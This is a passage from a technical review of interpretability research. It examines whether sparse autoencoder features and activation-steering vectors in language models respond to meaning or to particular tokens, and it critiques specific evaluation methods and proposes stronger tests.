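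When backtracking passages were rewritten without cue words, the passage-level feature detected 66% of the rewrites, while each of the two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. On the original passages, which had the cues, the token-level SAE with similar neighbouring features had the highest detection rate across the five patterns. Wang and colleagues report that the passage-level features mostly stayed below the detection threshold on texts with the cues but no reasoning.

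The low rates for token-level SAEs support Ma and colleagues' main finding in another model. The 66% result also shows that the model's activations contain information about backtracking that does not depend on the most obvious words, and that a single SAE feature can represent it. This is good evidence that the feature responds to meaning, and it suggests that reasoning features are missing partly because of how people train SAEs.

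The rewrites may still contain weaker cues. Wang and colleagues give "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" as an example of backtracking without "wait". It contains the cue "return" and also "another", one of the ten reasoning words that Galichin and colleagues used to select features. Averaging over a passage could let an SAE add up several such words. A stronger test would also remove any word that is much more common in backtracking passages than in other text.

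*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports another weakness of token-level SAEs. Small classifiers trained on token-level features to predict properties of a whole reasoning step did about as well as naive statistical baselines for most properties. Combining the features from all the tokens in a step gave similar results. But the properties included the length of a step and its first token, so the problem is not specific to meaning. Token-level features may be a poor summary of anything that extends over a whole step.

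### The same word in different senses

Testing a word with several senses makes it possible to change the meaning while keeping the token the same. Minegishi and colleagues built a test from 1,112 pairs of sentences, where both sentences in a pair share a word that is a single token in GPT-2 Small. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different senses in the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the same SAE feature was the most active at that word in both sentences.

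Recall is the share of same-sense pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-sense pairs with different top features. In ideal cases, the scores would be as follows.

| What determines the top feature | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The sense | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance | near 0% | near 100% | about 50% |

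High specificity alone is therefore weak evidence. Minegishi and colleagues confirmed this by testing an SAE that activated at random, and it reached the maximum specificity. They recommend looking at all the scores together.

Larger SAEs separated senses more accurately, up to around 49,000 features, where accuracy levelled off. The original SAE design, which uses the ReLU activation function, had a better balance of precision (how often a shared top feature means a shared sense) and recall than two newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU. The newer designs are meant to improve reconstruction with fewer active features, so doing better on the training objective did not mean separating senses better.

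SAEs trained on the output of the attention mechanism had much higher specificity than SAEs trained on the residual stream, as one would expect if attention supplies the context that distinguishes the senses. However, the attention SAEs had a lower combined score for precision and recall, so they also tended to use different features for the same sense.

Minegishi and colleagues name as a limitation that the top feature may have nothing to do with the word's sense. In one of their examples, the tokens most promoted by the top feature for "ball" in the sense of a dance include "oons", "istics" and "park", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". For the "ball" used in sport, the top feature promotes "handler" and "player". The test counts the pair as correctly separated because the features differ, although the first one seems to continue the string "ball" rather than represent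 a dance.

By default, they also trained their SAEs on sentences from the dataset that supplied the test pairs. An SAE trained on general text might have no features for the rarer senses. A fairer measure of a particular feature would record its activation on many sentences that use each sense, whether or not it is the most active feature.

### Separating topics and other concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared whole distributions of activations in this way, but for labelled concepts rather than senses of a word. Their datasets include news topics, emotions and parts of speech. They scored each feature by how much its activations differ between concepts, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They did the same for the model's own neurons and averaged the scores.

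In Gemma-2-2B, neurons averaged 0.37 on news topics, compared with 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. For emotions, the averages were 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45. On all five datasets, SAE features were better separated than neurons, and the larger SAE did better than the smaller one. This supports the claim that SAEs separate concepts.

But a word detector can also separate concepts. A feature that fires only on "touchdown" would be active almost entirely in sports news. Fereidouni and colleagues assign the highest possible score, 1, to any feature whose activations all come from one concept, so this feature would score 1. A feature that fired on just one text in the dataset would too. To test for meaning with this method, one could remove each topic's most typical words and see how much of the separation remains.

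### New text that resembles the old

The texts that activate a feature most can look like clear examples of a concept even if the feature doesn't fire on many other examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often features fire on new examples. They collected 15 short texts that activated a feature, asked a language model to write ten more like them, and measured the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity.

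Tian and colleagues deliberately did not give the language model a description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new texts less likely to activate it. They think this is because some descriptions were too general, which would also be a problem for anyone who relies on those descriptions as labels.

In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 2,061 features tested had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose automatic labels scored very well, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. A larger SAE may separate senses better, as in the test with polysemous words, but its features also fail to fire on more of the texts that match their apparent meaning.

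The low scores were not due to badly written texts. Human judges compared the texts, blind, with examples that had activated the same feature. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. So these features respond to something narrower than the concept a person sees in the examples.

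High sensitivity is consistent with a feature that responds to meaning and with one that responds to a particular token. In the paper's example, the original texts and all the new ones mention watermelons, so a feature that fires only on the token "watermelon" would have perfect sensitivity. Tian and colleagues checked that the new texts did not copy long passages, and only 3.1% of comparisons with the originals found a shared run of five or more tokens. This check does not rule out a single-token feature, because one repeated word is enough to activate it.

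Telling the language model to avoid every word on which the feature fired would turn this into a test of meaning. If sensitivity stayed high, the feature would be responding to more than those words. The filter on features would also have to change. Tian and colleagues excluded features that rarely fired or that often stopped firing when the text was cut to about 20 tokens. This removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, very probably including many that depend on longer context.

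### Translating the text

Translation replaces nearly every token but keeps most of the meaning, so it is one of the strongest tests of whether a feature responds to meaning or to tokens. The features in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on the same concept in several languages remain some of the best evidence that SAE features can track meaning. Later work on smaller models has often looked instead for features whose activation depends on the language.

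*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) used 1,000 English sentences and their translations for each target language. It averaged each feature's activation over the tokens in each sentence and selected the three features with the largest average difference between the two languages. Because the sentences in each pair mean the same thing, a large difference must come from the language or its tokens.

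A small difference between a feature's averages in the two languages does not show that the feature tracks meaning. Suppose it fires on 10% of the English sentences and 10% of the translations, but never on both a sentence and its translation. Its average would still be the same in both languages. To show that a feature tracks meaning, one has to check whether it also fires on the translations of the English sentences it fires on.

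*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, or 0.03%. The others may still depend on language. The 540 tend to fire often throughout text in their language, so a feature for the English word "bank", which fires rarely, would probably not be among them.

The same study found features shared by 9 to 15 languages mainly in the early and middle layers. It presents this as support for the view that early layers convert words into meanings that don't depend on language, and that late layers convert them back. But shared tokens could produce a similar pattern, because digits, punctuation and many names are the same in several languages, and token features are most common in early layers. Repeating the count without these tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

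*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compared classifiers for English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese text. For each language, it identified the 20 SAE features that mattered most to the classifier. The lists overlapped only partly, but the paper concludes that a significant subset of the important features is useful across languages. Classifiers generally did best on a language when they were trained on text in that language. These results are consistent with some features carrying over between languages and others depending on the wording of one language, although differences between the training texts could also contribute.

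A good translation test for a single feature would take sentences that activate it, leave out names and numbers, and translate them into a language with a different script. For comparison, the test also needs paraphrases in the original language and translations of unrelated sentences. Suppose the feature fires on 70% of the paraphrases, 65% of the translations and 5% of the unrelated translations (all invented figures). It would then respond to meaning almost as consistently across languages as within one. If it fired on only 5% of the translations, it would depend on the wording of the original language, provided the model handles the other language well enough for a fair test.

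## Testing what a feature makes the model write

Even if a feature fires on a concept in any wording or language, adding its direction to the residual stream may do something other than promote that concept. Arad and colleagues found a clear example in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, a feature that fires on the word "primary". According to the logit lens, the tokens it promotes most are spellings of "primary". But when they steered with it strongly after "She saw a", the model mostly repeated "school".

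Arad and colleagues say the model writes as if it were continuing from the word "primary". The feature's direction probably makes later layers process the current token as "primary" and predict the word that often follows it. The logit lens skips those layers, so its prediction was wrong.

At low strength, the model wrote about a woman dressed in black. At medium strength, it wrote "She saw a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son". Arad and colleagues list the second sentence as showing no steering effect, but the steering may have moved the text towards schools. A single sampled sentence could mention a teacher by chance, but a measure that only counts forms of "primary" would miss the change even if it were real.

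### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues give each feature two scores, one for the input that activates it and one for its effect on the model's output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature, a list they call ℓ.

For the input score, they collect 20 to 100 texts that activate the feature strongly and find the token in each text where the activation peaks. If T is the set of these tokens, then

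S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82. A feature with a low score could still be a word detector, because the score depends on both which tokens activate the feature and which tokens it promotes. For example, a feature that fired only on "primary" and promoted only "school" would score zero.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer with the feature at a factor of 10. They then take the token from ℓ that ranks highest in the model's prediction, with rank r and probability p:

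P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P with steering − P without steering

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma 2. The rank hardly affects the result, because at most 100 tokens can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and for any such token the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996. The unsteered term is close to zero on a neutral prompt. The output score is therefore almost exactly the probability that the model's next token will be one particular token from the list.

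The "primary" feature has an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 that promotes forms of the word "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. When steered with this feature at its best strength, the model wrote a sentence about a girl with messy hair. At a higher strength, it wrote only "hair".

Few features score high on both measures. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each network, input scores were mostly high and output scores were near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

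### What selecting by output score improves

To test whether the output score predicts successful steering, Arad and colleagues generated 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings and counted the tokens from ℓ in each text. The average count, which they call generation success, was about 0.5 to 0.6 across all features. When they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference.

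The output score predicts which features will steer the model, using only one forward pass. But the same token list defines both the score and the measure of steering success. A feature that makes "hair" the likely next token will usually also make "hair" appear in the next 20 tokens. The improvement from selecting features by this score would look the same whether the features represented concepts or only promoted words.

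The generated texts are better evidence of whether a feature represents meaning or token identity. One feature's top five tokens are "crime", "corruption", "violence", "fraud" and "crimes", and steering with it made the model write a sentence about committing murder. "Murder" is related in meaning to those words but would not normally come right after any of them.

Features that score high on both measures often behave differently. One has "contact" as its top token and made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Another has "long" as its top token and produced "term", and a third has "mission" and produced "statement". "Lenses" is unrelated to getting in touch with someone, but it often follows the word "contact". These features seem to depend on a word and its usual neighbours.

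Arad and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Features with input scores of 0.1 or more tended to generate words that had high pointwise mutual information with their top token, whatever their output score. The check covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but it suggests a simple way to read steered text. Words that could replace the target word are evidence of meaning, and words that usually appear next to it are evidence of token identity.

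### How AxBench scores steered text

Counting tokens can't show whether a text is about a concept, so many studies ask a language model to judge it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced a widely used procedure. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using descriptions of public SAE features. The steered model responds to ordinary instructions, and the judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for three qualities:

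- **Concept:** how well the response includes the concept.
- **Instruction:** how closely the response relates to the instruction.
- **Fluency:** how natural the text is.

The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on five instructions and test it on five others.

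Arad and colleagues used this benchmark to test their output score on Gemma-2-9B. The first three rows of the table are their own results, and they quote the rest from Wu and colleagues. Difference in means subtracts average activations, as described earlier, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
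| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unselected features, the scores rose by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. They suggest that their starting scores may have been higher than Wu and colleagues' because of different instructions or an unstable judge.

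The benchmark pairs each feature with one concept, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. The average for the selected SAE features therefore covers fewer, and possibly easier, concepts than the averages for the other methods. Scoring every method on only the remaining concepts would make the comparison fair.

### Whether the judge rewards keywords

Under the judge's instructions, which Arad and colleagues reprint, a text could earn points for keywords. For the concept score, the judge must ignore grammar and logical coherence, and gives 1 point if the concept is present but "minimally or awkwardly incorporated" and 2 if it fits naturally. The instruction score depends only on the topic.

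These rules penalise a text that repeats one word. "Hair hair hair" might get 2 for the concept, but it would get 0 for fluency and so 0 overall. The rules penalise an occasional keyword less. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a good pasta recipe but adds one odd sentence about hair. If the judge gives it 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other criteria, the response scores 1.5, well above the average for prompting. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

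Wu and colleagues control for word identity in another part of the benchmark, which tests whether a method can detect a concept in text. They include difficult counterexamples that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about finance, a counterexample could use "bank" to mean the side of a river. The steering scores have no equivalent check, although it would be easy to ask a judge whether each target word appears in the intended sense.

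### Counting the target words and then hiding them

One could separate the two explanations more directly by counting the target words in the steered text, replacing them with blanks, and asking the judge whether the concept is still present. The target words should include the words in the feature's label, its top logit lens tokens, and all their variants. The instruction and fluency scores should come from the original text, because blanks would lower them.

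The words around a blank can reveal the missing word, as in "she tied her ____ in a braid". Deleting the whole sentence is stricter. The comparison texts also need a similar number of blanks, or the judge might learn to recognise steered text from the blanks alone.

Even then, a word can influence the text around it. A language model reads its own output, so once it has written "hair", it is more likely to write "comb" or "braid". The masked text could be about hair even if the vector did nothing except raise the score of "hair". There are two ways to deal with this:

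- **Ban the target words.** If the model can't write "hair" but steering still makes it write about combs and braids, the effect does not depend on that word appearing in the text.
- **Measure related words on fixed text.** Give the steered and unsteered models the same neutral passage and compare the probabilities of "comb", "braid" and "shampoo" as the next word. The related words should have ordinary logit lens scores, so that the feature doesn't promote them directly.

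For a baseline, the tester raises the target words' scores without steering until the words appear as often as they do under steering, then masks them in both sets of texts. This baseline would make a comparison like Fang and colleagues' more informative, because the boosted words would influence later text about as much as the steered ones do. In the invented results below, two vectors look the same until the target words are masked.

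| Condition | Target words per 100 words | Concept score, full text | Concept score, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Boosted target words | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Vector A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Vector B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Vector A has no effect beyond that of the words it boosts. Vector B also changes the rest of the text, but it could still be boosting a much longer list of hair-related words.

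### Whether a feature promotes the same words everywhere

A feature that only promoted a fixed list of words would change the same token scores in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested for this in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed one feature at a time from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the change in all the token scores:

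Δ = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

Hoang and colleagues repeated this in every sampled context where the feature was active. If the changes a feature causes all point the same way, the average cosine similarity between pairs of them is close to 1. They call this pattern a directed ray. They also looked for less regular patterns, such as changes that stay within a few directions.

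One group of features came from a task about cities and countries. These features help change the country the model associates with a city, for example from France to Japan for Paris. Hoang and colleagues expected such features to have fairly stable effects because they relate to fixed facts. The table includes only features with at least eight usable contexts.

| SAE design | Features | Same direction in every context | Structure in a few directions |
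|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% |

The other group came from tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a random word that appeared earlier. Hoang and colleagues chose features that were active on at least 90% of the examples. They selected 239, counting a feature once for each task and SAE. Only three had a consistent direction, and most of the rest had no clear pattern or a diffuse one.

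These features still affected the model's accuracy on a task that required it to find certain words in the prompt and give the label that went with them. Removing nine such features from the TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

The results count against the idea that most features in this layer simply promote a fixed list of words. But layer 12 is in the middle of the network, and Arad and colleagues found high output scores mainly in the last third, so fixed word lists may be more common in those later layers. Removing a feature at its normal strength is also a much smaller change than steering usually makes.

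A feature's effect can vary with context without involving meaning. A copying feature could help the model write "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another without representing anything about fruit or vehicles. Its effect would depend entirely on token identity, even though it has no preferred token.

### Training features to stay active across neighbouring tokens

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) tried to separate meaning from wording during training. The topic of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while parts of speech and individual words change quickly. They therefore assigned 20% of the SAE's features to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group.

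Two reconstruction terms give the groups different jobs. In the first, the high-level features have to reconstruct the activation alone. In the second, all the features reconstruct it together, so the low-level features learn what the high-level ones leave out. A third term rewards high-level features for staying steady. If z_i is the vector of high-level activations at one token and z'_i is the vector at the token before it, the main part of this term is

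−(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s(z_i, z'_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_i, z'_j)) ]

Here s is cosine similarity and N is the number of token pairs in the batch. The loss falls when a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens in other pairs. Without the comparison to other pairs, the SAE could meet the steadiness requirement with features that never change. A second part of the loss makes the same comparison with the two tokens' roles reversed.

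The two groups represented different things. In Gemma 2 2B, Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jump in each feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations. This averaged 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones. In plots of a smaller model's features, the high-level group clustered exam questions by subject, while the low-level group clustered tokens by part of speech.

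However, a feature can be steadily active without representing a meaning. One feature in the steering experiment is labeled "words related to Colorado or colon". It belongs to the high-level group under the paper's numbering, even though those words have little in common except their first letters.

### Steering with temporal features

Bhalla and colleagues compared steering with their temporal SAE against steering with two Matryoshka SAEs, one of their own and one publicly available. They matched about 30 features by label and tried nine steering strengths. They used Llama-3.3-70B to grade each text from 0 to 3 on how strongly it contained the concept and on how coherent it was. The temporal SAE gave a better trade-off between concept strength and coherence, according to a plot without exact values.

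The published examples all begin with "We find". Steering with a temporal feature for medical case reports produced text about patients at all three strengths shown. Steering with a Matryoshka feature for medical research produced text about physics at the lowest strength, text about children with kidney disease at the middle strength, and a string of repeated digits at the highest. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that steering with low-level features makes a model repeat particular tokens, while steering with high-level features changes what the text is about.

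The experiment supports the second half of that claim better than the first. The repeated digits have nothing to do with medicine, so they look more like the output of a model breaking down from overly strong steering than like a feature promoting its own words. The same strength value can also steer the model more strongly with one SAE than with another. Bhalla and colleagues mention a simpler reason why a steady feature may steer better. Steering adds the vector at every token, and a steady feature is normally active at many tokens in a row.

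The experiment also compares different SAEs rather than the high-level and low-level groups within one SAE. By the paper's numbering, 7 of the 29 temporal features listed come from the low-level group, as do 14 of the 29 from the Matryoshka SAE trained with the same split. A more direct test would be to steer with high-level and low-level features from the same temporal SAE, using vectors of equal length, then count the target words and judge the masked text. If Bhalla and colleagues are right, the low-level features should produce more target words but lose more of their concept score when those words are hidden.

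### Whether interpretable features steer better

Interpretability scores usually measure how well a label predicts when a feature fires, so they may provide little information about steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They ranked the SAEs by average interpretability score and by average AxBench steering score, then compared the two rankings.

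The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between SAEs' interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, this would mean the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although the negative result could be due to chance. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better.

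Wang, Hu and colleagues also proposed a way to select features without a list of target words. They amplify a feature and measure the change in

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

where the sum covers the k most likely next tokens. They keep features that change C_k a lot in either direction. They interpret a low C_k as high confidence, but it can mean the opposite. With k = 2, C_k is 0.69 when both tokens have a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. This doesn't affect the selection, which ignores the sign of the change.

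| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in C_k | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, although the scores in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. They also divided the features into tiers by the size of the change, tested each tier for steering, and kept the best one for each SAE, so some of the advantage may come from that extra choice. Because the measure doesn't account for which tokens become more likely, a feature that made the model certain to write "the" could pass as easily as one that changed the topic.

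The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from selection was −0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. But the percentage gain doesn't measure how well an SAE steers after selection. If selection raised one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40 (invented numbers), the first would have the larger percentage gain, but the second would still steer better. To support their conclusion, they would need to compare interpretability with the steering scores of the selected features.

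## Keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the answer labels

Multiple-choice questions let an experimenter keep a token and change its meaning, the bottom-left cell of the two-by-two table above. The letter C can stand for "expected" in one prompt and "normal" in the next. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, published in August 2026, Gao, Peng and colleagues built steering vectors under one assignment of letters to answers, then tested the same vectors unchanged under other assignments. They built the vectors with contrastive activation addition (CAA), not an SAE, so the results are only indirect evidence about SAE directions.

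### How contrastive activation addition works

CAA is a version of the difference between averages described earlier. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) started with two-option questions, such as whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. They made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the desired answer and one ending in the other letter. They averaged the difference between the activations at the two letters over many questions, then added the resulting vector at every position of the model's reply.

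Because the activations come from the letter itself, the vector can include the difference between "A" and "B". If A is the desired answer in a share p of the questions, the vector contains

(2p − 1)(h_A − h_B)

where h_A and h_B are the typical activations at the two letters. This is zero when p is 0.5, but a fifth of the letter difference remains when p is 0.6. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter was the desired answer. Researchers still take activations at the letter, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) does for multiple-choice questions.

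Gao and colleagues took theirs one step earlier, at the end of a prompt that finishes with "Answer:". Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer but expected for the chef. While building the vectors, they always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. At "Answer:", a model that answers correctly is about to output C for the chef and A for the engineer. The difference between the two activations can therefore contain both the judgement and the next letter.

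The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all from 2024. Each vector was added once, at the end of the prompt, about three-quarters of the way through the model's layers.

### One vector, two predictions

This test applies the vector that points from "taboo" to "expected" to a prompt where A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. The vector should now favour A if it represents the meaning, but still favour C if it represents the identifier.

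Gao and colleagues measure both. If Δs is the change that steering causes in an identifier's log-probability, then in this example

semantic-label effect = Δs(A) − Δs(B)

extraction-index effect = Δs(C) − Δs(A)

The first compares the identifiers that currently mean "expected" and "taboo". The second compares the identifiers that had those meanings when the vector was built. The extraction-index advantage is the second minus the first.

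Both measures involve A, so they are not independent. Suppose a vector raises C by 1 and lowers A by 1, regardless of which answers the letters stand for. Its extraction-index effect is 2 and its semantic-label effect is −1, although it does not oppose the meaning. Over all six possible assignments, each letter stands for each answer equally often, so this overlap cancels out.

The table gives averages over the four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length.

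| A, B and C stand for | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original labels, the index effect and the semantic effect are the same by definition, so a score of 4.63 can't show whether the vector tracks the identifiers or their meaning. After reassignment, the index effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the semantic effect from −0.97 to 2.18. Across all six rows, the index effect averaged 3.6 and the semantic effect 1.0. If the two influences add, the identifiers account for nearly four-fifths of the original effect.

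### Separating the identifier from its row

In these prompts A was always on the first row and C on the third, so the vector could have been favouring a row. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues combined six assignments of meanings, three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, which makes 108 conditions. They matched the sets by index, so C, Z and 3 all have index 3. One condition looks like this:

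| Row | Identifier | Index | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | 3 | normal |
| 2 | X | 1 | expected |
| 3 | Y | 2 | taboo |

The same taboo-to-expected vector now favours X over Y if its effect follows the meaning, Z over X if it follows the index, and Y over Z if it follows the row.

They also asked each unsteered model which identifier stood for which label, and kept the 62 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and identifier set where the model answered reliably.

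| Model | Semantic-label effect | Extraction-index effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The index effect was larger than the row effect in every model. It was also larger than the semantic effect in three of the four models, but in Qwen the semantic effect was larger. Qwen contributes about 70% of the semantic effect summed over all four, so averaging the models makes the other three look more responsive to meaning than they are.

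The index effect also exceeded the semantic effect, by 0.43 on average, when each model's results were limited to the pairs of scenarios it solved under all six letter assignments. These came to 309 distinct pairs across the models. This check matters because the models were poor at the task. Without steering, they chose the right label only 47% to 51% of the time, and a model that can't tell taboo from expected has little meaning to put into a vector.

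### Why the effect carries over to other identifiers

Gao and colleagues built the vectors from prompts with A, B and C, but the vectors also raised Z relative to X, and 3 relative to 1. The index effect in Mistral was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. In the same order, it was 2.66, 1.55 and 0.43 in Qwen, and 3.36, 0.28 and 0.42 in Gemma. Much of the effect is therefore specific to the original letters. The rest can't come from the identity of the token "C", which was not among the options. It also can't come from a fixed row, because the row order varied.

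A plausible explanation is that the model represents its coming choice partly in a form that different identifiers share, such as "the third option", and later layers turn this into C, Z or 3. To find the part of each vector that affects the choice of letter, Gao and colleagues calculated which small changes to the activation would most shift the model's preference between A, B and C. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured most of these changes. The component of the vector along those directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared norm but kept 96.3% of the index effect. The rest of the vector kept 1.0%.

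The component also kept 95% of the full vector's effect with X/Y/Z and 83% with digits, even though Gao and colleagues had found its directions using only A, B and C. The rows were fixed in that experiment, so some of the transfer could depend on position. They caution that none of this shows that the model represents an abstract index. The output matrix might simply have similar columns for "C", "Z" and "3", which one could check by comparing them.

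Removing the letter component did not leave a vector with a strong semantic effect. The effect was 0.018 for the full vector and 0.006 for what remained. Both figures are on a probability scale, so they can't be compared with the figures above.

### Building the vector earlier

The index effect depended heavily on where in the prompt the activations were taken. When Gao and colleagues took them at the end of the scenario, before the question and the answer options, the effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. It stayed near zero when they scaled the new vector to the old vector's length or added it at the position it came from.

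The semantic effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so the earlier position did not give a cleaner vector for meaning. At that position, the model has processed the statement that the task is to classify a behaviour, but not the question or the three labels, and it may not yet have determined whether the behaviour is taboo.

Depth changed which effect was larger. With vectors of equal length, the semantic effect was larger than the index effect by 0.061 halfway through the layers, but the index effect was larger by 0.236 at three-quarters depth. This would make sense if models select the content of an answer before its symbol, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites evidence for that order in multiple-choice answering.

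### Exceptions on other tasks

On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the pooled index effect was larger than the meaning effect under all five reassignments. In Qwen, the meaning effect was again larger every time. Qwen was also usually the most accurate model on this task without steering, but accuracy alone doesn't seem to determine whether vectors follow meaning, because Gemma was right about 65% of the time and its index effect was still larger.

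Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, gave the opposite pooled result. The semantic effect was larger under all five reassignments, by 0.09 to 0.13 in probability. This may be due to the layer rather than the task. Gao and colleagues used earlier layers for three of the four models, at about half depth, and the semantic effect was also larger for NormBank vectors at that depth. Running Social Chemistry at three-quarters depth would show whether the task or the layer caused the difference.

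They also tested the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues published for the 2023 model Llama 2, using multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Three language models rated the open-ended answers from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice | Open-ended rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | clear increase | +1.60 |
| Refusal | clear increase | −0.13, compatible with no change |
| Sycophancy | no increase | +1.11 |

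When Gao and colleagues swapped the answer labels A and B, the vectors for hallucination and refusal had 0.94 to 1.10 times their original effect on multiple-choice answers, so these vectors followed the content of the answers. But the refusal vector did not make the models refuse more in open-ended replies, so a vector can pass a relabelling test without controlling the behaviour it is named after.

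### Averaging out the letters

Gao and colleagues also tried to correct the problem. They built a vector under each of the six assignments, averaged the six, and scaled the result to the original length. The index advantage fell in all four models, from an average of 0.58 to −0.96. Llama and Gemma switched to favouring the meaning, while Mistral still slightly favoured the index. The effect under the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but when the model answered with the label itself, the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91. They tested the averaged vector on the same six assignments they had used to build it, so the results don't show how it would perform with an unfamiliar answer format.

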